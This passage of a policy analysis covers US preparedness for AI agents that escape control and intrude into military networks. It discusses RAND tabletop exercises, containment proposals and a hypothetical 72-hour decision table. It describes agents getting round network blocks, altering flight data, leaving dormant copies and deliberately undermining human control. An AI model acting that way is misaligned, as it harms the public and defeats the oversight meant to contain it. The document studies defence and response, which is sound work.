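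In the first turn, all four groups discussed who was behind the attack, and their advice depended on the answer. If it was China, players saw an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was uncontrolled AI agents, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, and a President who mobilised in the first week would have had to ask Beijing for that help a week later.

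Investigators could plausibly find the culprit in a week if the AI's owner cooperates, as OpenAI did, but they might need much longer if the owner is hostile or missing. The wait is risky because players who feared another attack leaned towards more aggressive responses. A plan should therefore include useful steps officials can take before they know whom to blame.

Players called such measures "no-regret" responses. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and prepare to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The term understates the harm a false alarm could do. Isolating a data centre may be right whoever the attacker is, but if there is no attack, a hospital could lose its records for nothing.

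### What the players found missing

Players in every run wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines but did not know which ones those were. For lack of anything better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which covers much of the economy. They also doubted that the government could coordinate a shutdown with all the companies involved, some of them abroad.

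Players wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, trace its owner and tell an accident from an attack. Most people with those skills work for private companies. In all four runs, players also looked for ways to strike back at the agents, from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who co-wrote the exercise, found such weapons unreliable in his separate RAND paper.

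Two groups considered what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others objected that civilians could wreck equipment needed for the recovery. One group noticed that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks that every other recommendation depended on.

The government has since made some progress on this list. Players in every run wanted a back channel to China, and the two countries have now agreed to create one for AI incidents. In June 2026, the White House ordered agencies to begin setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government to address the shortage of experts. It also ordered plans for an AI test range and partnerships with companies, which may include joint mock attacks. The reserve and the partnerships had a deadline of 3 October. Specialists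 will be little help in the first six hours unless they already have security clearances and know where to report.

The exercise is good evidence of what officials would ask for, but weak evidence of what would work. RAND ran it only four times, with small changes along the way, and the results are players' opinions about an invented attack. RAND also chose many of the players for their interest in AI and built the story around loss of control, so their alarm is not evidence of how likely such an attack is. For an intrusion into military networks, the biggest gap is that everyone played a senior adviser, so the exercise did not test whether a general at Fort Meade could act before the committee met.

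Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which players might get some of the missing capabilities, or ready-made playbooks to criticise. Those runs would better test whether preparation helps.

### Other rehearsals

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held in Washington on 8 April 2025. The simulation began with ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference followed, along with hints that China had built artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people at most mental work).

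RAND's players all sat on one American committee, but in this exercise some participants played the Chinese government while others played the CIA and the State Department. This is an improvement because an opponent can surprise players in ways that a script can't. However, the institute published few results. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one for every contingency. This is one person's impression, but RAND's players also thought the country lacked a plan.

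The institute ran two exercises to check its advisers' suspicion that policymakers understood loss of control much less well than AI researchers did. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute concluded its advisers were right.

Government exercises have had other aims. In June 2024, CISA held the first federal simulation of an AI attack at Microsoft's offices in Virginia but did not disclose the scenario (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). In April 2026, the Army invited 14 senior security executives to the Pentagon for half a day (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). The aim was to adopt defensive agents faster, rather than to decide how to respond to an intruding one.

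Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

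The planning Curi describes is mainly political, especially educating members of Congress before they write laws in a hurry. An engineer who might get a call from Fort Meade at 3 a.m. needs different practice, such as checking that the caller is genuine and finding the right job to stop.

### What the proposals would have government do

By 2024, researchers were urging the US government to prepare for AI emergencies, before agents had broken into anyone's network by accident. Later proposals are more detailed but differ on where to start.

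In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments and AI companies agree on what counts as loss of control and how to recognise it. They also want governments to track computing resources, consider requiring companies to report incidents, and protect employees who raise the alarm. Companies would write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. In July 2025 there was still no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and OpenAI's response to its June 2026 alert shows why one is needed.

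Stix and colleagues would limit what an AI can do before anything goes wrong. An agency would look at where the AI works, what it could affect from there and what it has permission to do, then remove any access or permissions the task does not need. The contractor's agent on NIPRNet, for example, probably didn't need unrestricted access to outside websites to write code. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) add that agencies should treat AI models on sensitive networks as possible insider threats, much as they treat employees with security clearances. These limits would do a lot to contain a contractor's agent or the military's own, but little against a foreign state's agent, because that state sets its permissions.

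*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers what to do after prevention has failed. Responders would first contain the AI by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. They would then have to remove the threat before restoring anything, because a dormant copy could restart the crisis. In the least severe incidents, they would isolate a few systems and watch more closely. In the most severe, they might shut down power grids and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

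Gruetzemacher separates accidents from cases in which an AI is deliberately undermining human control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange or shut down a nuclear reactor. Against a hostile AI, he wants officials to authorise each increase in force, because the AI will adapt to what they do.

Officials would often have to choose before they knew which kind they faced. OpenAI's agents looked hostile, for example, and METR took weeks to work out their motive. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two kinds can overlap. A simpler rule would use automatic breakers for small, reversible steps in both cases and require a person's approval for anything larger.

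His framework also covers only catastrophes, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent stealing flight schedules would probably not qualify, so the military would need the other proposals, or its ordinary cyber rules, for at least the first day.

The proposals also leave open who should lead. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, would put the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of AI risks across the government. It also wants contingency plans and a working group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. The centre could help identify an unfamiliar agent, but it has no command authority. A plan could have a sample of the agent sent to the centre while commanders at Fort Meade give the orders.

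A plan also needs triggers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5 for loss of control over AI in general. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, Level 3 is a consistent pattern of them, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The Pentagon could assign a standing action to each level, such as shorter reporting deadlines from Level 3. It should rename the levels first to avoid confusion with the existing scale for cyber incidents.

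### What Washington has published

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the government's existing incident response plans. Ten months later the work was still at an early stage. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the standards agency NIST, is subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space".

Other published documents cover parts of the problem. A CISA playbook (2025) explains how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about AI-related security incidents. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 covers major cyber incidents of every kind, and CISA has released a draft update for public comment. The published sections of NSPM-11 do not require anyone to write a plan for AI incidents.

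A secret plan may exist, perhaps in the memorandum's classified annex. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers called its AI strategy "ad-hoc". Some secrecy is reasonable, since an intruder could also read a published plan. But engineers working the night shift at an AI company can't follow instructions they have never seen. The government could keep its military options secret and still tell these engineers whom to call.

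The people who would carry out a plan seem to see the lack of one as a problem. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey, so its gloomier findings call for some caution, but the complaint about speed fits what happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

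The White House already has a suitable group to write the plan, the Policy Coordination Committee that NSPM-12 set up. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House budget office have representatives on it, and the Justice Department, the Joint Chiefs and CISA may send advisers. The chair may also invite other agencies that run national security systems, so the State Department could join when the committee discusses foreign servers.

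### Seventy-two hours on one page

The table below follows the hypothetical intrusion from the first alarm at 2 a.m. to the end of the third day. The fallbacks are suggestions, not existing rules.

| Hour | What is known | Decision | Who owns it | If that person can't be reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One contractor's login is working on a dozen machines at one base | Isolate those machines? | Base commander | The duty technician isolates them under a standing order |
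| 6 | Several hundred sessions are using two logins and sending data abroad | Cancel both logins and block the server everywhere? | General Stanton | His named deputy decides |
| 7 | Nobody has recognised the agent | Give AI companies the stolen credentials and server names? | General Rudd | His deputy at the National Security Agency uses a release approved in advance |
| 10 | The agent has got round the blocks and is altering data that aircraft in flight rely on | Shut off the data? | Commander who runs the system | The watch officer follows the commander's written choice |
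| 14 | The server is in Frankfurt, and German officials have not answered | Disable it without consent? | President | Keep blocking it; the Secretary may act only to save lives |
| 26 | The agent is on a computer that processes missile warnings | Take the computer offline? | President | Leave it on and mark its data as suspect |
| 27 | Commanders want to send up airborne command posts | Tell Moscow and Beijing first? | President | The Secretary of State sends a notice the President approved in advance |
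| 48 | An AI company has found the stolen credentials in its logs and stopped its model, and most sessions have ended | Halt military preparations against a foreign state? | President | Preparations go no further |
| 72 | Nobody has seen the agent for a day | Reconnect the bases? | General Stanton | The bases stay disconnected |

The decisions at hours 0, 6 and 7 are the same whether the agent belongs to China, a contractor or nobody, so staff can practise them without agreeing on a culprit. The later rows show only one possible course of events. If investigators had traced the server to a known Russian intelligence unit at hour 14, the President would have faced different choices.

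People could easily draw the wrong conclusion at hour 48. The President should halt the preparations then, but investigators should keep looking for whoever launched the agent, because a foreign service could have been the company's customer.

At hour 72 everyone will want to reconnect, but a quiet day is poor evidence that the agent has gone. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, continued after many of its agents had stopped. Stanton could reconnect one base, watch it for several hours and then move on to the next.

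### How to judge a plan

A good plan names a deputy for every decision and makes sure the deputy knows when they are in charge and why. In January 2024 Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, went into intensive care, and some of his powers passed to his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, who was on holiday in Puerto Rico. Neither she nor the White House learned that he was in hospital until two days later.

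Deputies make a timely decision much more likely when a request has to pass through several people. Suppose a request needs four officials in turn, and each has a 90 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes. The chance that all four answer in time is only about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). If each has an equally reliable deputy, the chance that at least one of the pair answers in time is 99 per cent, and the chance that all four steps are completed in time rises to about 96 per cent. This assumes that the same fault does not make both people unreachable, so a deputy should work in another building and use a different phone system.

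No plan can name an ordinary deputy for the President. The Vice President can take over only if the President's powers pass to him under the Constitution, and a failed call does not transfer them. So for presidential decisions, the plan has to rely on permission given in advance or on a safe default.

Staff can test the communications by starting a drill with the suspect network off limits, along with any phones and address books that depend on it. They should then time how long Fort Meade takes to reach everyone listed in the table.

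Pre-drafted orders save time if they leave blanks for the details that will change. An order to cancel logins might leave space for the account names, the bases and the end time, with the legal reasoning attached. NSPM-12 requires the Committee on National Security Systems to keep its guidance on a portal with unclassified, Secret and Top Secret versions. The portal would be a convenient place for the forms, but the sensitive ones should be kept on the classified versions and on paper, because an agent on the unclassified network might read forms stored there and learn what the defenders planned to do.

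Every delegation should have an expiry date, because both the officials and the AI agents will change. A limit of 20 machines may be sensible for software that makes one mistake a month but too high after an update that doubles its speed. An officer who wants to renew a delegation should have to show what the software did under the last one.

The rehearsal should include the President. RAND's players could recommend military action without a President there to ask how sure they were or to say he wanted to phone Xi Jinping first. If he can't attend, someone who has held high office and knows how he thinks should take his place. In 1982 William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, played the President in a nuclear war exercise for the Reagan administration. A stand-in also lets a President avoid revealing how he would act in a real crisis.

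The organisers should make the drill hard for everyone else too. They could include a real engineer from an AI company, have someone play the Chinese government, and plant early evidence that points convincingly to the wrong country, as the Gulf traffic did in 1998. The President should be unreachable for one hour. If the players reach hour 72 without finding a wrong phone number or an order that nobody present is allowed to sign, the drill was probably too easy.
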